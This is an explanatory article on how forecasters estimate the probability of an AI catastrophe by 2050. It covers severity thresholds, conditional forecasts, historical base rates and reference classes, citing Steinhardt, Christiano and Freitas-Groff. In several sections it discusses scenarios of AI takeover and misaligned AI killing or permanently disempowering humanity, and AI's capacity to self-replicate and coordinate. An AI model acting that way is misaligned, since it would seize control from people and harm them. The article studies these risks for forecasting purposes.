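# Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050

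## What exactly is being estimated

AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and large survey panels have tried to estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe. This probability is informally called P(doom), short for "probability of doom", and people often quote a figure without defining doom or giving a date. Common deadlines are 2030, 2050 and 2100. No such catastrophe has been observed, so estimators can't calculate the probability by counting past cases. They rely on scenarios, step-by-step arguments, each other's opinions and comparisons with other disasters.

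Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ widely. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has given a figure below 0.01%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has given one above 95%. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about how AI will turn out, but a surprising amount of the spread in published figures comes from people answering different questions. A reader who doesn't check which question each figure answers will see some disagreements that don't exist and miss some real ones.

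### What a figure like 5% means

These figures are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something. Someone who says 5% thinks the event is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty. The rules of probability put some limits on these beliefs. For example, a person's probability that an event happens by 2050 can't be higher than their probability that the same event happens by 2100. But the rules don't determine the number itself, so one person can say 1% and another 50% without either being inconsistent.

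Calibration is the usual check on probability estimates. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she puts at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and finding that out takes many forecasts. An AI catastrophe by 2050 is a single event, and whether or not it happens, the outcome would not show that 5% was the wrong estimate in 2026. So we can only measure a forecaster's calibration on other questions and hope it carries over to this one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) polled 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and state that their averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

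One person can also give two different probabilities for the same event. An independent impression is the probability you reach by your own reasoning, before deferring to anyone. An all-things-considered probability also gives weight to what other people think, and is the one to use for decisions. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, has put his independent impression at over 50% and his all-things-considered probability at 10–20%. Independent impressions are usually better for averaging across a group, because if everyone has already moved towards everyone else, the average counts the same opinions several times. Most public lists of P(doom) figures don't indicate which kind they contain.

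### How bad

In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on a podcast that he saw maybe a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, Futurism reported. Other accounts put his estimate at 50%. These figures are compatible because they cover different outcomes. In a fuller breakdown that spring, he gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of very powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within those ten years, from any cause. Comparing his numbers with anyone else's requires knowing how bad the outcome must be, what part AI must play in it, what the forecaster assumes about the rest of the world, and the deadline.

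A common threshold for severity is the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start, or more than 800 million people at today's population. "Catastrophe" without further qualification means an event that meets this threshold, and an "AI catastrophe" is one with AI as its proximate cause. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this threshold and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions). Rose Hadshar wrote up their forecasts on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), uses the same threshold.

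The five-year window can exclude disasters that kill a large share of humanity slowly. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the 2022 results, concludes that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. An AI-driven decline that killed a fifth of humanity evenly over thirty years would not.

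The tournament's other event was "extinction", which meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Many writers care about something broader. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. "Premature" is needed because, as Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually anyway. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it. They allow that disempowerment could happen amid material prosperity.

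Because of that last endpoint, catastrophe and existential catastrophe overlap, but neither contains the other. A plague that killed 15% of humanity would count only as a catastrophe if humanity fully recovered, and a permanent loss of control in which nobody died would count only as an existential catastrophe. A person can therefore consistently give existential catastrophe a higher probability than catastrophe, even though it sounds worse.

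Other studies use much lower thresholds. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons between rounds. Their "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. LEAP also included a question about a "major harm event" of only 50 deaths.

| Event | Threshold | Possible without any deaths? | Where it appears |
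|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 10% of people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end | No | Hadshar; Forecasting Research Institute |
| "Extinction" in the 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | No | Hadshar |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment | Yes | Sienicki and Sienicki |
| "Catastrophic" harm in the Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion lost, or civilisation-scale harm to such things as democracy | Yes | Saeri and colleagues |
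| Major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Yes | Forecasting Research Institute |

The probability depends heavily on which row is being estimated. LEAP's median expert gave 62% to the major harm event by 2050, but between 1% and 5% to a catastrophe, depending on how fast AI progresses. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for 2050 was 0.73% for an AI catastrophe and 0.03% for AI extinction, a 24-fold difference. The AI experts' medians were closer together, at 5% and 1.1%. The size of the disagreement between the two groups therefore also depends on the row, with the experts' median about seven times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 37 times for extinction.

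### What part AI plays

LEAP asked about catastrophes that AI directly causes. Other questions also count people using AI as a weapon, or wars and pandemics that AI merely made more likely. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critique of the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, through how people use it. The same person's estimate is therefore under 3% or over 10%, depending on which causes the question includes. Christiano gives a 20% chance that most humans die, with 11 points for AI takeover and 9 for things like more destructive war or terrorism, either as a result of building AI or in the upheaval soon after.

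Types of AI catastrophe are hard to separate, even for people who try. Saeri and colleagues have one category for humans using AI as a weapon and another for AI with dangerous capabilities, where harm may come from misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledge that an AI that helps someone synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Before answering any forecasting question, it helps to check whether the question would count this case.

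The loosest wording in use counts every existential catastrophe that better development or governance of AI would have averted. Read literally, it includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved superhuman AI would have prevented if someone had built one. In LEAP, forecasters who attributed a large share of all catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so entangled with everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a smaller share to AI treated the non-AI dangers as substantial on their own. Two such forecasters could expect exactly the same disasters and still report different probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

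### What the forecaster assumes

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which is the share of cases where B happens in which A happens too. Many of the most quoted numbers about AI are conditional, but people tend to leave out the condition when they repeat them.

For example, Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that *if* anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone dies. A reader who expects a global ban could fully accept that claim and still think the overall risk is low. The Delphi study's estimates are also conditional. Its experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, assuming "business as usual", with no new measures specific to AI. The University of Queensland (2026) included this condition in its announcement ("If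 no action is taken"). With interventions that MIT Sloan describes as cost-effective and reasonable, the number of risks above the 10% threshold fell from 18 to five.

Questions that add a condition can also differ in other wording. After the 2022 tournament, its organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can substitute for human labour across the board) had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, but Hadshar records that the earlier question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later one asked about human extinction without specifying a cause. The superforecasters' tournament median for extinction from all causes was already 1%, so assuming AGI may have changed their estimates by much less than a factor of four.

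An unconditional forecast already includes the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that governments and companies will respond seriously, and puts the risk at 1% if they do and 30% if they don't. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. If a politician hears "about 4%" and cancels the precautions, the risk by her estimate becomes 30%. So a low forecast is not an argument against precautions, because it may be low only because the forecaster expects them to happen. Some LEAP forecasters, for example, doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold because they expected warning events to trigger protective mandates first.

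Such a forecast already includes people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe, and it is hard to estimate what the risk would be without them. Christiano put the probability that humans build AI systems that take over at 15%, and said it would be something like 50% if there were no effort at all to prevent it. He added that "no effort" isn't a fully coherent assumption. Companies want products that work, and it is hard to say where that ends and safety policy begins.

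### By when

If an event has the same chance of striking every year, converting between deadlines is easy. With a constant yearly rate h, the chance of getting through t years unharmed is exp(−h × t), so the probability of at least one event is

P = 1 − exp(−h × t), which rearranges to h = −ln(1 − P) / t.

From the end of 2026 to the end of 2050 is 24 years. A 5% probability over that period gives a constant rate of h = 0.0513 / 24, or about 0.21% a year. If that rate continues to the end of 2100, the probability reaches 15%. Dividing the probability by the number of years gives nearly the same rate when the probability is small, but too low a rate when it is large. For example, a 90% probability over 24 years is a rate of 9.6% a year, while division would give 3.75%.

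Assuming a constant yearly risk works tolerably for asteroids but poorly for AI, because the danger from AI depends on systems that may not exist yet. The yearly risk is presumably tiny before they arrive, jumps when they do, and later falls again if people learn to control them. In a made-up case, the crucial systems arrive in either 2035 or 2060, with equal chances, and bring a 10% risk of catastrophe within the following ten years and none after that. The true probability of catastrophe is then zero by 2034, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Someone who knew only the 2100 figure and assumed a constant rate would get 1.1% by 2034 and 3.4% by 2050.

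Real forecasts have the same uneven shape. Counting from the end of 2022, the tournament superforecasters' medians for an AI catastrophe (0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050, 2.13% by 2100) imply a yearly rate of about 0.001% until 2030, 0.036% from then until 2050, and 0.028% from then until 2100. The rate implied by the experts' medians also rises and then falls. These rates are rough because medians at different dates may not match any one person's forecasts. A constant rate fitted to the superforecasters' 2100 median gives 0.77% by 2050, which is close to their median for that date, but its figure for 2030 is about 22 times theirs.

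Forecasters on the site Metaculus expect the risk to come much earlier. Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) collects forecasts of the date of a catastrophe, assuming one happens. In a copy from December 2024, with 161 forecasters, the median was 2036 and the upper quartile was January 2051, so they placed about three quarters of the century's risk before 2051.

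A 10% probability of catastrophe by 2100 implies different probabilities by 2050, depending on how the risk is spread over the century. A constant rate from today gives 3.4%, and the Metaculus timing gives about 7.5%. The timing in the superforecasters' extinction forecasts, which put only about a twelfth of the century's risk before 2050, gives 0.8%. Timing alone therefore produces a ninefold range.

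An estimate for 2070 has the same problem. Hadshar lists the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 5% estimate for that year. Its first step is a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable by then to build the relevant systems, AI able to plan and act strategically. Adapting the estimate to 2050 means redoing that step for the earlier date and considering whether the later steps would have time to happen. Christiano's numbers have no calendar date, since his ten years start whenever powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2045 and most of humanity dies in 2054, that counts towards his 20% but falls outside a forecast for 2050.

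## How often catastrophes have happened

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened per year or per case. Recorded history contains at most two disasters that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Both candidates were plagues, and the later one ended in 1353. To estimate a yearly rate, forecasters must either use that small count or start from smaller disasters and make an assumption about how much rarer the larger ones are.

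### Steinhardt's list

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, who studies AI at the University of California, Berkeley, started from smaller disasters. He wrote a script that collected Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He left out genocides, because the tolls for wars mostly include them already, and technological disasters, because they killed far fewer people.

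This gave him 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. (The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China appears twice, as a war and as a famine.) He then picked out the "strict" catastrophes, which killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade. There are 17 of them, and Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, has dates and tolls for each. Five killed more than 2%:

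| Event | Years | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 122 million | 27.2% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 39 million | 14.9% |
| An Lushan Rebellion (China) | 755–763 | 13 million | 4.6% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 70 million | 3.1% |
| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 41 million | 2.2% |

The other 12 killed between 1.0% and 1.7%. They include the First World War, two epidemics in sixteenth-century Mexico and several famines in India and China. The labels in the draft's table give eight famines, five epidemics and four wars for the 17, but Steinhardt's text gives five wars and four epidemics.

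These labels are a simplification, because disasters cause one another. Famine had weakened Europeans before the Black Death reached them, and many deaths in the Taiping Rebellion were from drought, hunger or disease.

### From 1% to 10%

Eleven of the 17 strict catastrophes happened after 1500. Over the 523 years to 2023, that is about 0.02 a year, or two a century. To get from there to larger disasters, Steinhardt looked at how frequency changes with severity. He found that above 1% it falls roughly in proportion, so that an event ten times as deadly is ten times as rare (a pattern called Zipf's law):

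yearly rate of events killing at least a share r ≈ 0.02 × (1% / r).

For r = 10% this gives 0.002 a year, or one event every 500 years. Multiplying by 25 gives Steinhardt's figure of about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe in the next 25 years. Over the 24 years to the end of 2050, the constant-rate formula gives 4.7%.

The step from 1% to 10% is the weak point. Steinhardt takes his rate from the modern period, but the deadliest strict event since 1500, the Second World War, reached 3.1%. The only two events above 10% happened in the sixth and fourteenth centuries.

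The result depends a lot on those two plagues. Suppose frequency falls as 1/r^a, where Steinhardt's law has a = 1. A maximum likelihood fit to all 17 death shares gives a value for a of about 1.4, which lowers the chance of a 10% catastrophe by 2050 to 2.2%. Fitting only the 11 events since 1500 gives about 2.7, which lowers the chance to 0.1%. Neither fit is very reliable with so few events, but 1/r is clearly not the only law that fits the table reasonably well.

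The other option is to count past events without using the law. Two events in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.001 a year, half of Steinhardt's, and gives a 2.4% chance by 2050. This doesn't refute his figure, because at 0.002 a year the chance of seeing no such event in the 526 years since 1500 is exp(−0.002 × 526), or about 35%, and the chance of seeing two or fewer in 2,000 years is about 24%. A count of two is very weak evidence, and the standard 95% confidence interval around it runs from 0.00012 to 0.0036 a year, or from 0.3% to 8% by 2050.

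Even the count of two is uncertain. Steinhardt includes events lasting almost ten years, while the definition of catastrophe used here allows five. If deaths in the Plague of Justinian were spread evenly over its eight years, it killed 9.3% of humanity in any five of them and narrowly fails to qualify. On Steinhardt's dates, the Black Death killed about 19% of humanity in five years and does qualify, but it may not if its deaths were spread over decades. Steinhardt also warns that many historical death tolls are guesswork.

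### What to do with zero events

If neither plague qualifies, the observed rate is zero. A rate of zero would mean that a catastrophe is impossible, which nobody should conclude from a short run of luck. The best-known remedy is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If something has happened in s out of n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at

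(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule follows from treating every annual probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first, then updating on the data. After n years with no events, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). For the 526 years since 1500 and the 24 years to the end of 2050, that is 24 / 551, or 4.4%.

This is close to Steinhardt's figure, but the agreement depends on starting the count in 1500. Other starting dates give very different answers:

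| Count starts | Events above 10% | Chance of another by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, both plagues qualify | 2 | 3.5% |
| Year 1, neither qualifies | 0 | 1.2% |
| 1300 | 1 (Black Death) | 6.3% |
| 1500 | 0 | 4.4% |
| End of 1945 | 0 | 23% |
| End of 2022 | 0 | 83% |

The record could start in 1945, because nuclear weapons changed the danger, or at the end of 2022, because ChatGPT had just come out. The 2022 start gives a probability of 83% by 2050, which is absurd as an estimate. Before any data, Laplace's rule gives the event an average chance of 50% every year, and four years without a catastrophe do little to correct that. The rule is tolerable when the record is long compared with the forecast period, but when the record is short, the answer mostly reflects the starting assumption.

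A better approach is to start from the record before 1500 rather than from total ignorance. That record has two events in 1,500 years. Adding the 526 years since then, which had none, gives two events in 2,026 years, which is again about 0.001 a year.

### Missing events and a quiet period

Older disasters are more likely to be missing from the list. Only three of the 17 strict events began before 1300, although the list goes back to 230 BC. Steinhardt found that the rate of catastrophes seems to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every type of catastrophe. That includes famines, which better farming should have made rarer, so he thinks gaps in the older records probably explain the jumps. Such gaps make the early rate look too low. They matter less for disasters that killed a tenth of humanity, which are harder to overlook, but deaths in regions with few surviving records could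 still be missing.

The gaps also make it hard to tell whether the true rate has changed. Steinhardt ran two statistical tests on the decades from 1500 to 1900, and neither rejected a constant rate. He counts nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second half.

The strict list has no entries after 1945, but it is unclear how much this should lower an estimate. Luck could explain it, since at a rate of 0.02 a year there is a 20% chance of going 81 years without a catastrophe. Steinhardt also sees real causes. He thinks better food production and storage have probably made famine permanently less likely, and he credits American dominance for the decline in wars, though he worries that this dominance may be ending. Even if wars are rarer, the very worst war may not be less likely, because nuclear weapons have raised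 the damage one war could do.

It may be better to measure the rate of catastrophes per doubling of the world economy than per year. Steinhardt points out that the economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the nineteen centuries before that. If each doubling added the same risk, catastrophes should now be far more frequent per decade than they used to be. He doesn't see that increase in the data, though he would like someone to check more carefully.

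### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

Human extinction cannot appear in the historical record because nobody would be left to write it down. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was large or small. This observer selection effect could make the past look safer than it was.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) imagine a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. There is no eruption in 50% of possible histories, and people survive one in another 5%. So among the histories in which people still exist, only 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%, include an eruption. They conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their own past. For events that nobody could survive, they think historical estimates deserve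 no confidence.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this is a mistake. Suppose people look back over n periods and find k eruptions. If p is the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one, the probability of that history, with people still alive at the end, is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k eruptions among n periods. The survival term q^k has no p in it. It multiplies the result by the same amount for every candidate value of p, so it can't favour a high value over a low one. The value that best fits the evidence is still k/n, the observed frequency.

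Thomas shows that the factor of 5.5 disappears because two effects cancel. If survivors already knew p, they should expect to find fewer eruptions than p alone suggests. But they are trying to estimate p, and their long survival is strong evidence that p is low.

His argument seems right for this kind of model. It depends on the premise that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people exist, and Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute that. The dispute hardly matters for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, because the surviving 90% could record it. If such an event also had a 1% chance of ending the species, Ćirković and colleagues' own formula would give a correction of at most about 1%.

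### The risk of natural extinction

The dispute matters more for human extinction, which has never happened. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses our survival so far to put an upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes combined, including ones nobody has thought of. It assumes this risk is constant. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be 10% if the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, and about one in a million if it were 1 in 14,000. The true risk is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

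Here too the starting date matters:

| Survival counted from | Yearly risk probably below | Yearly risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| Early *Homo sapiens* fossils in Ethiopia, 200,000 years ago | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco, 315,000 years ago | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to 0.03% over the 24 years to the end of 2050, and a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 comes to 0.003%.

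Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled observer selection. A species may need a long time to develop science, so that only lucky survivors can study their own past. If science comes from a single chance development, correcting for this loosens the limits by less than a factor of two, even when that development is extremely unlikely. The correction becomes large only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to appear, which they find implausible. Thomas argues that no correction is needed, because correcting would discard the evidence that humanity survived long enough to develop science.

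The limits also fit other evidence. Extinct species of early humans typically lasted around 620,000 years in the fossil record, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Steinhardt lists one possible near miss, the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago, as killing 97% of humanity, but *Extinction of the human species* reports that newer evidence makes such a near miss unlikely.

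Low natural risk is little evidence that modern dangers are small, because the argument covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put the chance that it would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 alone was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. Modern conditions can also make natural dangers worse. The review cites the researcher Seth Baum's warning that the 1 in 870,000 figure does not account for how ancient hazards might interact with a fragile modern civilisation.

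### What the historical rate covers

The historical record supports a roughly 1–5% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050, with 2.4% as the simplest estimate. This covers all causes combined, in a world without advanced AI. It may overstate the risk from plagues and famines, since medicine and farming have improved. It could easily understate the risk from nuclear war, because no past war shows what a large exchange of modern weapons would do. The review cites a model in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, although other researchers predict much less smoke and milder effects.

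AI caused none of the past catastrophes, so its risk has to be added to the historical rate. Steinhardt starts from 5% over 25 years and expects AI to add another 10 percentage points, a figure he does not derive from the list of past disasters. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI alone at 5%, about the same as Steinhardt's figure for all the older causes combined. We can't tell from the historical rate whether the experts were right. Using 2.4% as the probability of an AI catastrophe would treat plagues as evidence about AI, and using it as an upper limit would assume that AI can't make the world more dangerous than it has been.

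## Which past events resemble advanced AI

A base rate for AI catastrophe has to come from past events that resemble advanced AI. A set of such events is called a reference class, and advanced AI fits into several. It is a new technology, it may become more capable than existing species, and people have warned that it could end humanity. Each class has a different rate of catastrophe.

Using past events to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe raises the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, each class gives it a different probability, and counts of past cases alone don't show which class to use. An insurer has the same difficulty with a sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons, because sixty-year-olds, smokers and runners die at different rates. The insurer can narrow the class to people with all three traits, if enough of them exist. Narrowing the class for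 advanced AI to technologies more capable than people at most tasks leaves no past cases.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief still face a version of the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An AI catastrophe by 2050 is an individual case.

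### New technologies and failed warnings

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out that none of the many technologies people have invented has caused a catastrophe, even by Steinhardt's looser 1% standard. This is partly because Steinhardt classifies deaths in the world wars under war, although modern weapons made those wars deadlier. His count of zero may therefore mislead anyone who would call a war fought with AI weapons an AI catastrophe.

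Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which won a prize in a 2023 contest that the funder Open Philanthropy held, turned the zero into a rate. He went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. For s extinctions among n inventions he used a relative of Laplace's rule,

(s + ½) / (n + 1), which is 1 / (2n + 2) when s = 0.

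His results for the fifty years after an invention imply a count of 81 inventions, which gives 0.6%. He also grouped the inventions into distinct categories, and those results imply a count of nine, which gives 5%. The estimate therefore depends on choices such as whether to count the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb as one invention or two.

This is also the closest thing to a count of failed predictions of doom. A longer list could include every religious prophecy of the end of the world, but those failures are weak evidence about a warning that rests on a specific mechanism. Thomas's argument against the anthropic shadow would also apply to the objection that a correct prediction of extinction would have left nobody to count it.

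### The arrival of a more capable species

Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread around the world, many large mammals died out. Of the 493 species over 10 kg that Steinhardt tabulates, 168 (34%) disappeared. (His text calls this a share of all mammals, but his table includes only those over 10 kg.) The loss was 10% among species of 10–50 kg and 79% among those over 1,000 kg. It was 67% in Australia and its neighbouring islands and 66% in North America, but only 5% in southern Africa and Arabia. Steinhardt would normally expect about 4% of species to die out over 40,000 years, so the 5% loss is close to normal.

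He attributes the difference mainly to evolution. African mammals evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, so they had time to develop defences, while those in Australia and the Americas met skilled hunters suddenly. Climate change also contributed, and may have caused most of the losses in Eurasia.

Most predators never drive a species extinct, because prey evolve defences and predators starve when prey becomes scarce. Humans escaped both limits by entering places where prey had not evolved defences against them, and by eating many kinds of food, so they could survive when one became scarce. AI would also be new to its potential victims. But at present it depends on people to run power stations and chip factories, somewhat as a predator depends on its prey. That dependence gives some protection against human extinction, but much less against the death of a tenth of humanity.

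The rate for this class depends heavily on whether the class contains only humans. Freitas-Groff starts from an estimate that half of large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. He adds that the other great apes are also fairly intelligent, and as far as he knows none of them wiped out another species. Averaging over eight great ape species lowers the rate from 50% to 6.25%, and averaging over 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11%. Humans are the closest match to a superhuman AI, but one species is too small a class to give a reliable rate.

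Other human species may be a better comparison than mammoths, since they competed with *Homo sapiens* for similar resources. In the forum discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff guessed that *Homo sapiens* may have driven one of roughly 18 such species (5.6%) to extinction. He thought climate explained most of the other losses, and he didn't count species that merged with ours by interbreeding. He thought the evidence was too unclear to treat human species as a separate reference class, but it led him to give more weight to species in general.

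All these figures measure extinction, which is much rarer than losing a tenth of a population. Freitas-Groff cites an average decline of 69% in wildlife populations since 1970, so the species comparison suggests a higher probability of catastrophe than of extinction. But humans took thousands of years to exterminate the large mammals, and only 24 years remain until the end of 2050, which suggests a lower probability.

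### Conquest

Societies conquered by others with better technology have often lost their land and government, and sometimes most of their people. Steinhardt notes that disease killed more people than war did in the European colonisation of the Americas. AI doesn't carry germs to which people have never been exposed, although someone could use it to design them. Death rates from these conquests are therefore a poor guide to deaths from AI.

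Conquest is more informative about permanent disempowerment, because a people can lose control of its future while most of its members survive. Freitas-Groff considered including the disappearance of indigenous peoples, and cited a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out, but he excluded these cases because many involved absorption or assimilation. Neither he nor Steinhardt calculates how often conquered peoples survive but lose control of their future, so the analogy is a reason for concern but doesn't provide a base rate.

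### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff collected several measures for each class and averaged them. Within a class he weighted measures equally by default, gave less weight to near-duplicates, and sometimes adjusted for how convincing he found them. Across classes he gave the most weight to more capable species, then to known extinction threats such as asteroids and bioweapons, and far less to the rest. His results for extinction over fifty years were:

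| Class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species lost to a newly capable one | 0% | 67% | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | 2 in 10 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Present AI systems | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, with his weights | – | – | 3.75% | 0.03% |

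The 67% is the share of large-animal genera (groups of related species) that died out after humans arrived. The figures for product defects range from the chance that recalled meat kills someone to the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. Neither has an obvious connection to human extinction, and Freitas-Groff also finds this class uninformative.

He is even less confident in the figures for present AI systems. He extrapolated them from at most a few dozen deadly incidents to eight billion deaths, and none of the curves he tried passed a test of fit. The geometric mean in that row is higher than the highest estimate, which is impossible. The maximum listed appears to be the ten-year figure, because his highest yearly rate would give about 0.5% over fifty years.

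For the species class, he also had to decide how fast AI would act, and he mixed two assumptions. If AI moves at the pace of a biological species, the rates based on humans fall to zero over fifty years. If its pace depends on how much computation it performs, the full historical rate applies. His arithmetic mean for this class is 6.69% in the summary but 8.24% in the detailed section, so the second digit isn't reliable.

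Freitas-Groff's overall answer changes by a factor of more than 100 depending on whether he uses an arithmetic or a geometric mean. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is 5%, while the geometric mean (taken over the odds) is about 0.1%. They differ this much because the arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest values, while very small values greatly lower the geometric mean. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next-lowest value.

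If the weights are the probabilities that each class is the right guide to AI, the arithmetic mean is the correct way to combine the estimates. A geometric mean makes more sense for several rough measurements of the same quantity, but the figures for mammoths and recalled meat measure different things. So the arithmetic mean, 3.75%, seems the better summary of his classes, though it still depends on the weights. Weighting the five classes equally would give 2.6%, or 1.6% without the species class. Using only known extinction threats would give 0.005%.

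A forecast for 2050 must also account for when superhuman AI arrives. Freitas-Groff presents the range as a risk by 2070, but he counts the years from that arrival. If superhuman AI arrived in 2040, only ten years would remain before 2050, and his arithmetic mean for the risk in the first ten years is 1.0%.

Freitas-Groff's estimates for takeover are much higher. He asked what share of the resources now available to humans AI would control, and got an arithmetic mean of about 16% over fifty years. He included governments and companies as a reference class because they combine many minds and already control much of the economy. But AI could control resources without disempowering people, who might still decide what the AI does. He treats all of these numbers as starting points, and his final probabilities are higher.

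### Steinhardt's list of drivers

Steinhardt looks for the properties that past catastrophes had in common and asks which of them AI shares. He looked at extinctions of other species as well as disasters that killed people, and found five kinds of driver:

- very large natural events
- self-replicating organisms, especially ones to which their victims have not adapted
- coordinated groups of humans
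- political repression or disruption
- the after-effects of other catastrophes.

His explanation is that anything with a global impact must either start at that scale or have a way to reach it, such as replication or coordination.

AI has several of these properties. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and humans have had no time to evolve defences against it. Steinhardt thinks humans evolved to coordinate in groups of about 150, whereas developers could train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size if they solve some technical problems. AI might also cause political unrest by displacing workers. But it could help prevent famines, slow climate change and make people richer. Steinhardt gives these benefits limited weight because many technologies have similar ones, while almost none are adapted self-replicators that can coordinate.

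This explains why AI might be unusually dangerous, but a shared property doesn't justify a shared rate. Bayes' theorem shows what is missing:

P(catastrophe | property) = P(catastrophe) × P(property | catastrophe) / P(property).

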